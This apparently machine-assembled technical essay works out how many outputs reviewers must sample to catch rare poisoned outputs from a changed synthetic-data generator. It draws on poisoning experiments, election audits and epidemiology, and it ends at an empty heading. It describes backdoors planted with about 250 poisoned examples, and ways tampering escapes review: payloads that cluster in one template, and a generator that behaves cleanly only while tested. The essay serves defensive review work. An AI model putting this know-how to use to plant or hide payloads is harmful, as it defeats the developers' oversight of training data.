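# Sample sizes for catching rare poisoned outputs from a changed synthetic-data generator

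## What is being checked, and three views of how to check it

Synthetic training data is text that one language model writes and another learns from. Developers turned to it because good human text is running short. *BeyondWeb* (2025) describes a "data wall", a point beyond which information-dense web text becomes prohibitively scarce. Liang, Ye and colleagues note in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) that model-written text now goes into almost every stage of development, from pretraining, in which a model first learns to predict text, to the fine-tuning that shapes how it answers questions.

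A generator is the model that writes the synthetic data, together with the prompts, settings and filters around it. Developers change their generators often, mostly to get better or cheaper data. Someone with access could use such a change to put harmful content into a very small fraction of the outputs, and a model trained on those outputs could learn a hidden behavior. A reviewer can guard against this by comparing a sample of the new outputs with a sample of the old ones before approving the change. How large the sample has to be depends on how rare the harmful outputs are and on whether the reviewer would recognize one, and neither is easy to know in advance.

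### The parts of a generator

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual sequence. A generator produces raw text from a small set of seed material, a curation step filters and scores it, and a new model trains on what remains. The developer evaluates that model and may then use it as the generator for the next round. Some generators write from an instruction alone, while others rephrase existing web pages, which *BeyondWeb* describes as the practical choice for pretraining.

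A developer can change the generator's model weights, prompt templates, sampling settings or filters. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and they change when the developer fine-tunes the model or swaps in another. The prompt templates are fixed instructions into which the system pastes each source document. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used one that begins "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ", and others that turn a web page into a table, a tutorial or a math problem. Sampling settings control how random the output is. The best known is temperature, which controls how readily the model picks a less likely next word. The generator in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at temperature 0.7. Filters then discard some of the outputs.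 That generator had a light filter that dropped texts of fewer than about 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while other developers have a second model judge every answer.

### How much generators write

A fine-tuning set can be fairly small. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes one of about 930,000 model-written samples, or some 850 million tokens. Pretraining sets are far larger. FinePhrase, an open dataset by Niklaus and colleagues, has 1.35 billion samples and 486 billion tokens, or 360 tokens per sample (own calculation). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the Trinity Large model: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text and 800 billion of code. The report gives these amounts in tokens, not outputs, but at FinePhrase's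 average length they would come to roughly 22 billion outputs (own calculation). This estimate is loose because the two projects' texts may differ considerably in length.

Reading even a million outputs at a minute each would take one person about eight working years (own calculation), so nobody will read every output. The generator is much smaller than what it produces, and a change to it may be a single line. It therefore makes sense for a reviewer to approve the generator once and let that approval cover everything it writes, much as a software team reviews source code rather than every result the program returns.

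The comparison with source code holds only in part, because a reviewer can read a new prompt template in a minute and see that a temperature has changed, but can't read new weights that way. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity*, a report on defending AI systems against secret modification, that poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model, whereas security tools can flag a code edit. They add that the model generating synthetic data must be uncompromised, because a compromised one could pass hidden loyalties to its successors through the text it writes. A sample of outputs is one of the few things a reviewer can examine when the change is in the weights.

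### The payload and the running example

A payload is content planted in an output to give the model trained on it a hidden behavior. For example, a programming tutorial might be sound except for one deliberately unsafe line. Often the behavior is a backdoor, meaning that it appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. A backdoored coding assistant might write unsafe code only when a user's files mention the name of a certain company, which is the trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because testers have no reason to supply the trigger.

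A run is all the outputs a generator produces for one training set, and N is the number of outputs in the run. The payload count, k, is the number of poisoned outputs left in the run after filtering, since only those reach the new model. The payload rate, p, is k/N. The sample size, n, is the number of outputs that reviewers examine from one generator, so if they read 400 outputs from the old version and 400 from the new, n is 400.

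One example will serve throughout. A developer generates a run of N = 1,000,000 outputs, and k = 250 of them carry a payload, so

p = k / N = 250 / 1,000,000 = 0.025%, or one output in 4,000.

The value of N is close to the size of the 930,000-sample fine-tuning set. The value of k comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which found that 250 poisoned documents could backdoor models of very different sizes. Its main experiments concerned pretraining, so combining the two numbers is an assumption, made for convenience, and it probably makes the reviewer's task easier. In a run as large as FinePhrase, 250 poisoned outputs would be one in 5.4 million (own calculation).

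Liang and colleagues measured something close to the rate at which a tampered generator would produce payloads. They poisoned models with existing methods, had them answer ordinary queries, and found that the share of answers carrying the payload stayed below 0.1%. They concluded that training on synthetic data strongly resists such attacks, because ordinary queries seldom touch the poisoned subject. In a collection of 939,343 fine-tuning queries, only 0.09% were related to one topic they tested.

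The result is reassuring mainly because it is expressed as a percentage. In the running example, 0.1% would be 1,000 outputs, four times the 250 payloads that are supposed to matter (own calculation). The measured share was below 0.1%, perhaps far below, so the result neither establishes nor rules out that 250 payloads would get through. Liang and colleagues also assumed an attacker with no control over the queries. That assumption fits a poisoned model that a developer downloads in good faith, but not a colleague who is editing the prompt templates, so the low rate is less reassuring against such an insider.

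### How reviewers measure a check

A check can use human readers or a detector, a program that scores outputs and flags suspicious ones. Its sensitivity, s, is the chance that it flags a poisoned output it examines. Its background flag rate, b, is the share of clean outputs that it flags. Suppose reviewers run a detector with s = 80% and b = 1% over 4,000 outputs from the running example. On average, the sample contains one poisoned output, which the detector has an 80% chance of flagging. It also flags about 40 clean ones (own calculation). Someone then has to review the flagged outputs more closely to determine whether any are poisoned, a step called adjudication.

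Sensitivity is hard to know before an attack. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples to see whether a filter catches them. Reviewers could estimate s the same way, but only for payloads that resemble the planted ones.

Two further measures apply to statistical tests, which raise or don't raise an alarm based on a sample as a whole. The significance level, which reviewers choose beforehand, is the chance of an alarm when the thing tested for is absent. At 5%, about one clean run in twenty raises an alarm. Power is the chance of an alarm when a payload is present, so a test with 80% power misses a fifth of the poisoned runs. Reviewers can always increase power by accepting more false alarms, so either figure means little without the other.

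An A/B comparison compares outputs of the old generator with outputs of the new one. An A/A comparison compares two batches from the same unchanged generator. Generators write partly by chance, so these two batches never match exactly, and the A/A comparison measures the size of that mismatch, the noise floor. If a generator opens 11.5% of its outputs with the same phrase, chance alone will typically move that share by about 1.4 percentage points between two batches of 1,000 outputs (own calculation, one standard error). An A/B difference of one point would therefore be within the noise. A payload at the rate of the running example can move the share by at most 0.025 points.

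### Something was meant to change

People submit a change to a generator for approval because they want its outputs to differ. The difference they openly intend is the declared change, for example shorter answers after an edit to the prompt. The reviewer has to find out whether the outputs differ only as declared. If the new generator were supposed to behave exactly like the old one, the reviewer could treat any difference above the noise floor as cause for alarm, but here the declared change is expected to produce a difference too.

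Honest changes can be very large. Niklaus and colleagues gave several small models the same math-problem prompt. In batches of 1,000 outputs, 115 of Qwen 3's began with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Every Qwen 3 output had both a problem and a solution section, but only 68% of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs opened with the word "Problem:". A developer who switched from SmolLM2 to Qwen 3 for honest reasons would set off any general test for differences. By comparison, at the rate of the running example, 10,000 outputs would contain only two or three payloads.

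A little notation shows where the trouble lies. Write P_old for the distribution of the old generator's outputs (how likely it is to write any given text), P_declared for the outputs that the honest change alone would give, and P_payload for the poisoned outputs. The new generator's outputs then follow

P_new = (1 − p) × P_declared + p × P_payload.

An A/B comparison measures the distance from P_old to P_new, and nearly all of that distance comes from the declared change. The payload is in the difference between P_declared and P_new. For any output property the reviewer counts, that difference is at most p, here 0.025 percentage points. The switch between the two models changed the share of a single opening by about 11 points, some 450 times as much (own calculation). A reviewer who knew what to look for could ignore the openings and count the payload's marks. Otherwise, the reviewer needs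 a clean sample of P_declared for comparison, and the obvious source is the generator under suspicion.

Even small edits pose this difficulty, because a developer declares an edit but not its effects. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) varies one setting of a generator at a time. In one variant, the temperature falls from 1.2 to 0.6, but a reviewer can't tell from those two numbers how the wording of the answers should shift. In another, the judge that rejected bad answers now accepts everything. This lets in wrong answers, and also questions that the pipeline used to drop because too few of their answers were accepted. A reviewer who expected only the wrong answers could mistake the new questions for tampering, or could dismiss real tampering as another side effect.

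### Three views of the check

Banerjee and Aarne want more than one person to authorize any change to a dataset or filter, and they want developers to record which model generated each synthetic sample. They also observe that finding a few hundred poisoned documents by sampling or manual inspection gets harder as datasets grow. Their proposal leaves open what the second person should examine before approving a change, and how much of it. There are three answers, each with its own literature.

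One view is that reviewers should inspect a fixed share of every run, say 1%. If an attack needs only a few hundred payloads whatever the size of the dataset, a fixed-size sample will contain fewer of them as runs grow, so the sample has to grow with the run.

The opposing view is that a small statistical comparison is enough. Reviewers draw hundreds or thousands of outputs from the old and new generators and test whether the two sets could have come from the same source. Model equality testing, a method for telling whether two models behave alike, works this way. The sample size depends on how big a difference the reviewers want to detect and hardly at all on the size of the run.

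Advocates of replay would have reviewers regenerate some of the outputs with a trusted copy of the generator and look for any that don't match. A random seed is a number that fixes the generator's random choices, so the trusted copy should write the same text when given the same seed. Reviewers don't need to know what a suspicious output looks like to make this comparison.

Most of the research behind these views addresses related problems, so applying its results to a changed generator is an inference. The case for inspecting a fixed share draws on work about poisoned web pages. Souly and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training examples. They regard tampering with the public web as practical and say that the feasibility of poisoning fine-tuning data is less well studied. They study how much poisoned data is needed to compromise a model, and do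 not compare an old generator with a new one. Statistical comparison comes largely from audits of commercial model services, where a customer wants to know whether the provider has secretly swapped the model. In those audits any difference is a sign of a problem, but when a change has been declared, some difference is expected. Replay was developed to verify that a provider ran the model it claims to have run. A matching replay shows that the output came from the stated generator, but not that the generator is clean.

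## How many outputs must be sampled to meet a rare payload

People who hold any of the three views can accept the same basic arithmetic, because every check depends on drawing a poisoned output. If the sample contains no payload, a reader can't recognize one, a statistical comparison can't reveal one, and a replay of clean outputs will match.

### The chance of catching at least one

Suppose a reviewer draws one output at random from the new generator. The output is poisoned with probability p, and the reviewer flags a poisoned output with probability s, so the chance of catching a payload on this draw is ps. The chance of not catching one is 1 − ps. Over n independent draws, the chance of never catching one is (1 − ps)^n, which gives the detection formula:

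chance of at least one catch = 1 − (1 − ps)^n.

For a 95% chance, (1 − ps)^n has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − ps). The logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and when ps is small the logarithm of 1 − ps is very nearly −ps, so

n ≈ 3.0 / (ps) for 95%, and n ≈ 4.6 / (ps) for 99%.

In the running example, p is one in 4,000. For a 95% chance of catching a payload, a reviewer who recognizes every payload needs about 12,000 outputs, and one who recognizes half of them needs about 24,000. For a 99% chance, they need about 18,400 and 36,800 respectively (own calculations).

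Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, solve the same problem for officials who check electronic vote counts against paper ballots. They turn the 95% result into a rule of thumb that the sample should be large enough to contain three bad items on average. An average of one is not enough because the number varies by chance, and about 37% of samples would contain none, compared with about 5% when the average is three.

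The table applies the detection formula to the running example (own calculations).

| Outputs examined | Payloads in the sample, on average | Chance of a catch if s = 1 | Chance of a catch if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 22% | 12% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 12,000 | 3 | 95% | 78% |
| 24,000 | 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

The last column is probably too optimistic. It holds only if the reviewer's misses are independent, meaning that overlooking one payload doesn't make overlooking the next more likely. For example, a detector might recognize half of all kinds of payload and miss the other half. Reviewers who tested it on a mixed set of planted samples would measure s = 0.5. But if an attacker used only one kind, the detector would recognize either all of the payloads or none. With 24,000 outputs, the chance of a catch would then be about 50% instead of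 95%, and a larger sample would hardly raise it (own calculation).

Reviewers can stop as soon as they confirm a payload. In the running example, with s = 1 and a planned sample of 12,000, they would stop after about 3,800 outputs on average (own calculation). This rule saves no reviewing on a clean run, and most runs are presumably clean.

### What a clean sample rules out

Now suppose that reviewers examine n outputs and find no payload. They can use the detection formula in reverse, to find the highest payload rate that would still leave a sample clean 5% of the time. With s = 1, that rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and the solution is approximately

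p = 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, says the rule's origin is unknown and dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The usual reference is a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues drew surgeons' attention to that paper in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. They calculated upper limits on the risk for published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

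The rule is a close approximation. The exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives from the binomial distribution. For 10,000 clean outputs, the exact limit is 2.995 in 10,000 instead of 3 (own calculation). This limit is the one-sided form of an interval that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes it as by far the most widely used exact interval. Reviewers who use statistical software should check whether it reports a one-sided or two-sided interval. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n, because half of the permitted error is assigned to the lower end (own calculation).

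A clean sample of 10,000 outputs is therefore consistent with a payload rate of up to 0.03%. At that rate, a run of 100 million outputs would contain 30,000 poisoned ones, and a run of one million would contain 300, more than the 250 in the running example. If reviewers recognize only half of the payloads, the upper limit doubles to 0.06%, or 60,000 poisoned outputs in the larger run (own calculations).

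The 95% confidence level describes how often the method works. If the true rate of poisoned outputs were above the limit, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no poisoned outputs. The chance that this particular generator is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely tampering was to begin with.

No sample can bring the limit down to zero, either. Veterinary authorities have the same problem when they want to declare a herd or a country free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that absolute proof would require testing every animal with a perfect test, so the authorities have to state how much uncertainty remains.

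*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more samples, and warns that evaluations with few samples may give a false sense of security. If a behavior is much rarer than one in n, a sample of n outputs will almost always contain no examples of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that an observed rate of zero can't distinguish a true probability of 10^−10 from one of 10^−20.

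### A limit on any test

A short proof shows that no test of randomly drawn outputs can manage with far fewer outputs than a reader who recognizes every payload would need. This applies even to statistical tests, which can use patterns across a whole sample and need not depend on somebody recognizing a single bad text.

Assume that the new generator produces a poisoned output with probability p each time it writes, and otherwise writes just as the old generator would. This makes the reviewers' task easier, because no declared change also alters the outputs. Let α be the significance level of their test.

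With probability (1 − p)^n, a sample of n outputs contains no payload. It is then statistically identical to a sample from the old generator, so the test raises an alarm with probability α, exactly as it would for a clean generator. With probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, the sample contains at least one payload, and the best that any test could do is to raise an alarm every time. Adding the two cases gives

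power ≤ α(1 − p)^n + 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − (1 − p)^n (1 − α).

At a 5% significance level, a power of 95% requires (1 − p)^n to be at most 0.05/0.95, so n must be at least about 2.94/p. In the running example, that is 11,800 outputs, compared with 12,000 for the perfect reader. A power of 80% requires at least 6,200 outputs, and with 1,000 outputs no test can have a power above 26% (own calculations).

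The proof holds for any test, including a neural network or a panel of experts. It also holds if the reviewers have unlimited old outputs, because those look the same whether or not someone has tampered with the new generator.

The limit can't be tightened, because a perfect reviewer who also raised an alarm on a random 5% of the samples without payloads would reach it exactly. Those random alarms would be pointless in practice, but they show that the limit is achievable in principle when payloads are obvious. When payloads resemble clean outputs, reviewers will need more outputs.

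How many more outputs reviewers must sample depends on how closely the poisoned ones resemble ordinary ones. Statisticians study a version of this problem, called sparse mixture detection, in which a few unusual values are mixed in with many ordinary ones. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Ying, 2018) summarizes a result by Ingster about the most powerful test available. The result describes a boundary that depends on how rare the unusual values are and how much they differ from the rest. Below it, the test's power is no better than its significance level, so reviewers might as well raise alarms at random. Above it, the power approaches 100% as the sample grows. Suppose, for example, that a million measurements follow a bell curve, except that 250 of them come from the same curve shifted upward. By the standard formula for the boundary, no test can reliably detect the presence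 of these 250 values unless the shift exceeds roughly 1.7 standard deviations, even though all of them are in the sample (own calculation).

The limit also applies when the generator has a declared change. The proof then compares the poisoned generator with P_declared, a clean version with the same change, and α is the chance that the clean version triggers an alarm. An A/B comparison that detects the declared change itself will almost always raise an alarm on the clean version too, so α is close to 1 and an alarm is no evidence of a payload.

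To get below the limit, reviewers need information that random outputs don't provide, and some methods for finding rare behavior use such information. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes how to estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer samples, which requires the model itself and a judge that can recognize harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test query was to produce a given behavior. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and used the trend to make forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

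Both methods start from a behavior someone has already defined, but a reviewer may not know what the payload looks like. The trend that Jones and colleagues found also may or may not hold for tampering. They studied undesirable behaviors, such as helping with dangerous chemistry, that some queries bring out more readily than others. A payload planted in one template might be common there and absent everywhere else, so outputs from the other templates would contain no sign of it.

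### Sampling a finished run

The formulas so far assume a generator with unlimited output. A finished run has a fixed number of outputs, N, of which k are poisoned. Reviewers can sample from it without reading any output twice, so they need a slightly smaller sample.

Suppose that reviewers inspect a randomly chosen share f of the run. Any given payload has a chance of 1 − f of lying outside that share, and the chance that all k payloads do so is at most (1 − f)^k. (It is slightly less because each payload that escapes leaves fewer uninspected places for the others.) Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

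share to inspect for 95% = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

The formula doesn't include the size of the run. For k = 250, the share is 1.19%, or about 11,900 outputs in a run of one million (own calculation).

Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006) proposed nearly the same formula as an estimate. Aslam and colleagues then proved that the formula never gives too small a sample and that, at 95% confidence, the sample is at most about three items larger than necessary. In their main example, a county has 400 voting precincts, and officials want to know whether 10 or more of the counts are wrong. The rule of three gives a sample of 120 precincts, but 103 are enough because officials have no reason to check a precinct twice.

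The table shows how the required share depends on the payload count, for a reviewer who recognizes every payload (own calculations).

| Payload count, k | Share to inspect for 95% | Outputs to inspect if N = 1 million | Outputs to inspect if N = 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 | 25.9 million |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,200 | 5.8 million |
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 | 2.95 million |
| 250 | 1.19% | 11,900 | 1.19 million |
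| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 | 299,000 |

This is consistent with the earlier result that n depends only on p and s. Aslam and colleagues illustrate that result with white sand in which a certain fraction of the grains are black. If the sand is well mixed, a handful will very likely include a black grain, whether it comes from a cup or a beach. The comparison holds as long as the fraction is the same in both. If someone scatters 250 black grains over the whole beach, a handful will almost certainly miss them.

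The two formulas agree, and the disagreement is over whether the payload rate or the payload count stays constant as runs grow. A sample of fixed size is enough for a run of any length if the rate is constant, but if the count is constant, as the experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest, the sample has to grow in proportion to the run.

Sampling a flat percentage isn't automatically right either. California required its election officials to audit 1%, and Aslam and colleagues object that such a rule has no general statistical justification. By the rule of three, a 1% sample gives 95% confidence of catching at least one bad item only when at least 300 items are bad. It would catch a payload 92% of the time if the run contained 250, but only about 40% of the time if it contained 50 (own calculations).

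Election officials can use the margin of victory to calculate how many bad items matter. If a candidate won by 1% of the vote, and nobody would risk altering more than a fifth of the votes in any precinct, then reversing the result would take false counts in at least 2.5% of precincts, which is 10 in 400. Reviewers of synthetic data have no such margin, so they have to take k from experiments on how many poisoned examples a model needs, and those experiments can't cover every model and every attack.

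If the reviewer misses some payloads, the share should be divided by s. With s = 0.5 it becomes 2.4%, or about 23,800 outputs in the running example (own calculation). Detectors that also flag clean outputs need a further adjustment. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a method by Cameron and Baldock for animal tests that make both kinds of error. The method gives the largest number of positive results at which the analyst can still conclude that the disease is rarer than a chosen level.

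### Payloads that cluster

Payloads may not be spread evenly through a run. An edit to one prompt template affects only the outputs from that template. A payload may also depend on the subject, as in the experiments by Liang and colleagues. Whether this unevenness matters depends on how reviewers choose their sample.

Suppose the outputs in the running example come from 2,000 templates, with 500 outputs from each. The payload is in half the outputs of a single template, or 250 in all. Three groups of reviewers each read 12,000 outputs.

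The first group reads six outputs from every template, 12,000 in total. Six of these come from the poisoned template, and the chance that all six are clean is (1/2)^6, or 1.6%. The second group picks 24 templates at random and reads all 500 outputs from each. It is certain to find the payload if it picks the poisoned template, but it misses that template 98.8% of the time. The third group samples at random from the whole run and misses the payload about 5% of the time, the same as if the payloads were scattered (own calculations).

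Reading every output from a few templates is a form of cluster sampling. Stevenson explains that its main advantage in animal health is that visiting a few farms and testing many animals at each is easier than visiting many farms. Reviewing text requires no travel, so that advantage doesn't apply, but reviewers might still sample clusters by accident, for example by opening the first few files of a run whose outputs are stored in template order.

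Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which a clustered sample has to be larger than a simple random one to be equally informative. If reviewers take m outputs from each of the clusters they pick, the design effect is

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation that lies between clusters instead of within them. It is 0 when outputs in the same cluster are no more alike than outputs across the whole run, and 1 when all the outputs in each cluster are the same. One of Stevenson's examples is a survey of whether villagers still use cooking stoves that a charity gave them. With 75 households in each village and ρ = 0.20, the design effect is 15.8, so the survey needs almost 16 times as many households as it would if the answers were independent.

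In the template example, ρ is about 0.5 because one template is half poisoned and the others are entirely clean. With m = 500, the design effect is about 250, so the second group's 12,000 outputs are equivalent to only about 48 independent ones. A sample of 48 independent outputs would have a 1.2% chance of including a payload, which agrees with the 98.8% chance of a miss (own calculations).

Stevenson gives typical values of ρ as 0 to 0.05 for diseases that don't spread between animals, and describes values above 0.4 as uncommon. The ρ for a planted payload could easily exceed these values. It also depends on where the attacker put the payload, which reviewers don't know beforehand. It seems safer to choose a method that doesn't require an estimate of ρ than to increase the sample size based on a guess.

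The first group used stratified sampling, which meant dividing the run into known subsets, called strata, and sampling from each. This did better than random sampling because a random sample of 12,000 contains six outputs from the poisoned template on average, but sometimes contains only one or two, or none. If reviewers take the same share of every stratum, stratifying never makes a miss more likely. The chance of a miss is about the same as for a random sample when payloads are spread evenly over the templates, and it falls as they are spread more unevenly.

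The qualification about equal shares matters when templates differ in size. Suppose one template wrote half of the run, including all 250 payloads. Only one in 2,000 of its outputs would contain a payload, and a reviewer who read six of them would miss the payloads 99.7% of the time (own calculation). One solution is to read a few outputs from every template and then draw most of the sample at random from the rest. Aslam and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for a proposed law that would require officials to audit at least one precinct in every county. Officials would first pick one precinct from each county and then draw the remainder at random. When counties are of similar size, this adds little to the total number of precincts audited.

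Stratifying by template also requires a record of which template produced each output, and payloads may cluster by something nobody thought to record, such as subject or writing style. A simple random sample gives the same protection however the payloads are arranged, so it makes sense to draw a large part of any sample this way.

### Before approval or after the run

To sample before approval, reviewers run the new generator on test inputs and examine the outputs. The formulas then apply to the payload rate in the test. Reviewers can extend the result to the training run only if they assume the generator behaves the same way in production.

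That assumption can fail without any deception. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* defines the probability of a rare output relative to a particular distribution of inputs, and a different set of inputs may give a different probability. If a payload appears only in texts about banking, and none of the test documents are about banking, the payload rate in the test is zero. The assumption can also fail if someone edits the generator after its approval, or if the generator produces clean outputs whenever it is under test. A larger sample does not help in any of these cases.

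Reviewers can reduce the risk by drawing test inputs at random from those the real run will use, and by making sure the approved version is the one that runs. To remove the assumption altogether, they have to sample the finished run before anyone trains on it. Aslam and colleagues describe the same order of events in an election, where the adversary tampers with some of the counts before the officials choose their sample. Each count is already either sound or false by then, and likewise a text already in a file can't change because a reviewer picks it.

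Sampling works only if the developer fixes the contents of the run before the reviewers draw their sample, and then trains on exactly those files. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, would let the reviewers confirm that the files are the same. Nobody who could have tampered with the generator should be able to predict or influence which outputs the reviewers choose. The reviewers should also sample after filtering, since the payload count includes only the payloads that remain then.

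The disadvantage is that the developer has already paid for the run by the time reviewers find a payload. The result also applies only to that run, but approval of a generator is supposed to cover everything it writes. Combining results from several runs requires assuming that they all had the same payload rate. For example, if reviewers found nothing in 12,000 outputs from each of ten runs, the upper limit on that rate under the rule of three would be 3 in 120,000, or 25 payloads per million outputs (own calculation). If only the tenth run were poisoned, only its 12,000 outputs could reveal this, and the limit for that run would be ten times as high, at 250 per million.

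## The view that a fixed share of every run must be inspected

In the running example, a sample of 12,000 outputs and a 1.19% share of the run are about equally likely to catch a payload. The table shows how these chances change as runs grow, assuming an attacker still needs only 250 payloads and the reviewer recognizes every one (own calculations). Inspecting 1.19% of the run gives a 95% chance of catching a payload in every row. The last row is a run the size of FinePhrase.

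| Outputs in the run | Payload rate if k = 250 | Chance of a catch with 12,000 outputs | Outputs in a 1.19% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 4,000 | 95% | 11,900 |
| 10 million | 1 in 40,000 | 26% | 119,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 400,000 | 3% | 1.19 million |
| 1.35 billion | 1 in 5.4 million | 0.2% | 16.1 million |

The case for a fixed share depends on the empirical claim that a model needs about the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data surrounds them. Souly and colleagues note that earlier work on pretraining instead assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, for example 0.1%. If every attack needed 0.1% of a run, the payload rate would never fall below one in 1,000, and a sample of about 3,000 outputs would be large enough for a run of any length. Attacks on large models would also take a great deal of work, since 0.1% of the training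 text for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained would be about 155,000 poisoned documents (own calculations).

### Poisoning during pretraining

To find out whether the number or the percentage of poisoned documents matters, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio recommended by earlier research on efficient training, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each set and ran every combination three times.

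The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the answers. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text had visibly broken down at that level. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed.

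The 250 poisoned documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model at the standard amount of text, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked in both models and tended to appear at a similar stage of training, after they had been trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

The larger models in this comparison also had more clean text, which makes the result harder to interpret. A larger model may learn from fewer examples, and this could have hidden any weakening of the attack by the extra text. Souly and colleagues discuss this possibility. The versions with half and double the usual text help to rule it out, because the attack was about equally effective in all of them even though the amount of clean text varied fourfold and model size stayed the same.

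Souly and colleagues also experimented with Pythia, a family of open models released with intermediate training checkpoints. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with 0.1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, using a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, and the percentage made little difference.

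They found one exception to the constant count. A model trains on one batch of examples at a time and adjusts its weights after each. When a large part of each batch was poisoned, the attack took more poisoned examples in total, perhaps because the number of adjustments matters as well as the number of examples. This would rarely help a reviewer. If a developer shuffled the data in the running example and trained on it in batches of 32, fewer than 1% of the payloads would share a batch with another payload (own calculation).

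It is less clear how many generator outputs would have the same effect as 250 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, but the samples in FinePhrase average 360. If the effect depends on the amount of poisoned text, an attacker would need nearly 1,200 outputs of that length, and reviewers could inspect 0.26% of the run instead of 1.19% (own calculation). The experiments varied the number of documents but not their length, so they don't show which one matters. They were also much smaller than the largest runs, with at most 260 billion training tokens, about a thirtieth of the synthetic text that went into Trinity Large (own calculation).

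### Poisoning during fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to the running example, which is the size of a fine-tuning set. They are also a cleaner test, because the researchers kept the same model and changed only the data.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it would refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the number of poisoned examples and used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean ones, with five experiments for each combination. Whether the backdoor worked depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and using a hundred times as much clean data made little difference.

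The poisoned models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused those with a similar-looking phrase in its place. Ordinary testing would therefore probably miss the backdoor, which strengthens the case for inspecting the data.

The researchers then repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The harmful-request backdoor needed more poisoned examples than it had in Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. They also tested the backdoor that switches the model to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With all three, its success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest (own calculation).

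Souly and colleagues fitted formulas for the success rate to these results. In the fine-tuning formulas, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. Going from 100,000 examples to a million would add one or two to the number needed, and going to a billion would add about four to six (own calculation). The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit nearly as well within the range they tested, and that small changes to the data could lead to a different formula. The running example is ten times as large as their largest dataset, so applying the formulas to it requires extrapolation, but nothing in the results suggests that the number needed would suddenly start to rise sharply.

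If 90 payloads were enough in a run of one million, only one output in about 11,000 would be poisoned. Reviewers would need to examine 3.3% of the run, or 32,700 outputs, for a 95% chance of catching one (own calculation). The running example's figure of 250 payloads comes from pretraining, so it may understate how many outputs reviewers of fine-tuning data need to examine.

The count also depends on how the developer trains. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch changes the weights, in GPT-3.5-turbo models with 1,000 training examples. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the highest setting and 90 at the lowest. A reviewer who approves a generator may not know what learning rate the developer will use, and the developer may not have decided yet.

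### What the experiments leave open

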